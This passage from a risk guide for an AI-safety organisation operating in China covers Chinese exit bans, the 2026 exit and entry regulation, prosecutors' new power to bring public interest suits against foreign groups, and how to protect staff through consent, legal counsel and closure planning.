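China sometimes detains foreigners instead of just deporting them. Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that publishes policy research on conflicts. Chinese officers detained him in Beijing in December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States. Prosecutors charged him with spying for foreign parties. He spent more than 1,000 days in custody and left China on the day the executive was allowed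 to fly home. Many governments called his detention hostage-taking, which Beijing denied. For other foreign policy researchers, it matters that the crisis had nothing to do with Kovrig's research.

### Exit bans and the 2026 regulation

An exit ban is an order that stops a person from leaving China. Officials could already issue one under Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. That article covers Chinese citizens whose departure a ministry believes "may endanger national security or interests", according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). Courts can also stop Chinese and foreign parties to unresolved civil cases from leaving.

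Under the State Council regulation in force since 15 September, officials may stop three groups of Chinese citizens from leaving the country, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026). The first group is people who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The other two matter more to an AI-safety organisation.

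The bans apply to people who have broken the law abroad in ways that endanger national security, and to people who have breached technology export rules. According to Global Times' *China unveils new exit-entry administration rules*, a ministry or the government of the person's home province decides on bans for conduct abroad, after a Chinese diplomatic mission has verified what happened. The commerce ministry or another national department decides on technology bans. A ban for conduct abroad lasts at most three years, but the newspaper mentions no maximum for a technology ban.

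Officials must normally give the person written notice of the ban, stating the facts, reasons, legal basis and remedies. They may withhold it if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to UDN's *大陸祭出入境新規 加嚴管制 915上路*. Those exceptions could apply to a researcher accused of taking technology abroad. Without a notice, the person may learn of the ban only at the airport and have no document to contest.

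The government justifies its exit and entry regulation partly on grounds of crime and safety. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists protecting travellers among the regulation's aims and says ministries must publish warnings about dangerous destinations. At a press briefing described by Song and Guan (2026), officials said the regulation filled gaps left by the older law. They have pointed to citizens who leave to work in cross-border gambling and telecoms fraud, and to people who transfer technology illegally after leaving. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing, called the rules urgently necessary for national security.

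HRIC objects that a citizen can lose the right to travel because of an embassy's report, without a charge, a court hearing or a chance to mount a defence. It asks whether attending a rally, giving an interview or donating to an organisation abroad might be grounds for a ban. Attending a scientific conference should not be, because the regulation requires an illegal or criminal act. But "national interests" is a broad term, and the person would have to contest the decision after returning home.

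Some Chinese internet users complained that the rules put county police in charge of opaque border controls, according to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*. This is less true of bans over conduct abroad and technology, which higher authorities decide. The same article notes that anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials check it. A conference host should therefore describe a visit fully, including any policy session, and should not call a working meeting a holiday.

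### Lawsuits by state prosecutors

China's legislature adopted the Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law on 6 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many commentaries from the summer predate its adoption and describe it as a draft. Prosecutors began bringing public interest suits in a pilot programme in 2015, mainly over pollution, unsafe food and the loss of state property. Legal Daily, an official newspaper, reports that the rules for these suits were spread across dozens of laws and left prosecutors unsure when to sue. The new law gathers them into 53 articles.

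Article 52 matters most to foreign groups. Its single sentence lets prosecutors sue foreign organisations and individuals over illegal acts that harm China's national or public interests. Lawfare noted that the clause was missing from the first draft in October 2025 and appeared in the second in June. Article 3 lists the usual subjects of these suits, including the environment, food and drug safety, and the misuse of many people's personal information. The adopted text does not make clear whether a suit against a foreign group must fall within one of them. If it must, the most likely ground for suing a safety group is that it collected Chinese users' conversations with a chatbot.

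Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, described the discretion in the draft clause as "limitless" in CNA's *China is building more legal tools for foreign-related disputes* (2026). Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School read the clause more narrowly, as confirming that prosecutors may pursue foreign defendants as part of their existing duty. Both spoke before the vote, but the sentence remained in the adopted text. Mint's *China sharpens tools for hitting back at foreign sanctions* cited essays in the prosecutors' own newspaper that favoured such suits against foreign measures, including the "blockade of important technologies". A group lobbying for limits on chip sales to China has reason to read those essays carefully, although lobbying for a measure is different from imposing it.

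These are civil cases, and the law includes safeguards. Prosecutors must prove the harm, the defendant may appeal, and investigators may not detain anyone or freeze property. But the Civil Procedure Law applies to matters the new law does not cover, and it allows courts to freeze a defendant's assets. A court can order the defendant to stop the conduct, pay compensation or apologise, and can publish the judgment at the defendant's expense. A group with no money or staff in China could probably ignore a judgment for some time, but its director might be barred from leaving China on a later visit, because parties to civil cases can face exit bans.

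### How likely any of this is

Nobody can give a reliable rate for exit bans or informal warnings, because the Chinese government does not publish the number of bans and the warnings leave no record. The academics Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 cases of foreigners barred from leaving between 1995 and 2019, counting only cases that became known. Safeguard Defenders, an advocacy group that Dahlin helped to found after leaving China, estimates that tens of thousands of Chinese citizens are under exit bans at any one time. Neither figure measures the risk to a researcher, since many bans arise from unpaid debts.

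The known cases are a biased sample. The worst cases attract attention while years of uneventful work go unreported, which makes the danger look greater than it is. But some harm also goes unreported, because families keep silent in the hope of leniency and groups that close after a warning may never explain why.

There is no widely known case of officials closing, raiding or prosecuting an AI-safety group in mainland China. This is mildly reassuring at best, because few such groups exist and most of the field's work takes place inside state-controlled institutions. People in the AI industry have faced travel restrictions, including the founders of Manus over its sale to Meta.

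A registered group that does technical work with a Chinese institution can realistically expect a delay, a refused approval or an awkward conversation over several years. Losing a host or an office is less likely but plausible, especially during a diplomatic quarrel. Prosecution is improbable, but becomes more plausible if the group handles confidential material for foreigners, pays people outside the lawful channels or starts organising the public. Even a small chance of prison deserves separate treatment from ordinary project risks, because the organisation cannot compensate someone for imprisonment.

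### What to settle with staff beforehand

A careful group first writes down who would be held responsible for each activity. The law can hold the chief representative of a foreign organisation's office, and others "directly responsible", liable for a breach. If a Chinese non-profit or company fails to pay a judgment, a court can stop its legal representative from leaving China. A Chinese partner who signs a police filing and an assistant who collects data for a foreign colleague also face risk. The group should not put its most junior Chinese employee's name on a form just because the director lives abroad.

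The consequences for staff depend partly on their nationality. Chinese citizens cannot ask a foreign embassy for help, and China does not recognise dual nationality, so it may refuse consular visits to a Chinese employee who also holds a foreign passport. Staff with family in the mainland also have to consider the risk to their relatives, as the treatment of Cheng Yuan's wife shows.

Consent means little if an employee signs a general form on the first day of work. The organisation should explain the particular task, the laws that apply and the worst plausible outcome, in the employee's own language. It should ask again when the work changes, for example when a foreign government becomes a partner in a testing project. Employees need to be able to refuse and be given other work at the same pay, with no mark against them. The organisation should also promise in writing what help it can afford,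 such as legal fees and salary during a detention.

Legal counsel is easiest to arrange before anyone needs it. A lawyer who handles registration and contracts is rarely the right person for a national security case, and the organisation's lawyer may have a conflict of interest in representing an accused employee. Each person at risk can choose in advance a Chinese criminal lawyer and a relative authorised to instruct that lawyer. These arrangements may still fail. In the Changsha case, officials replaced the lawyers the families had hired and said the detainees had dismissed them.

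People and organisations can challenge many of these measures. They generally have 60 days to ask a higher authority to review an administrative penalty, or six months to sue. A review is worth considering when officials have made a factual mistake, such as treating a properly filed workshop as an unregistered one. It is much less promising when they cite national security, and a small group may fear that a regulator it sues will refuse its next application. Defendants in criminal cases can appeal, but Chinese courts convict more than 99 per cent of those they try. A higher court rejected the appeals of Xu Zhiyong and Ding Jiaxi.

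The group should agree in advance who may speak publicly if an employee disappears. Publicity can bring diplomatic help, but officials may also punish it, and the family will face the consequences. The detained person, through instructions left beforehand, or the family should normally decide whether to go public. A foreign headquarters that needs a press statement for its donors should wait for that decision.

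Planning for closure protects the staff who remain. A group can keep a reserve for wages, severance pay, rent and tax, and name a partner that could take over a course or a public dataset. A Chinese non-profit must settle its debts under official supervision before it deregisters, and its founders cannot divide what is left among themselves. When a foreign office closes, its parent must deal with what remains and is still legally liable. Both should follow a normal schedule for keeping and deleting records, and delete nothing once they know of an investigation, because destroying evidence can be a crime. Closing this way is far easier while the group still holds its seal and can use its bank account, so the board should decide in advance which refusal or warning would make it start closing.
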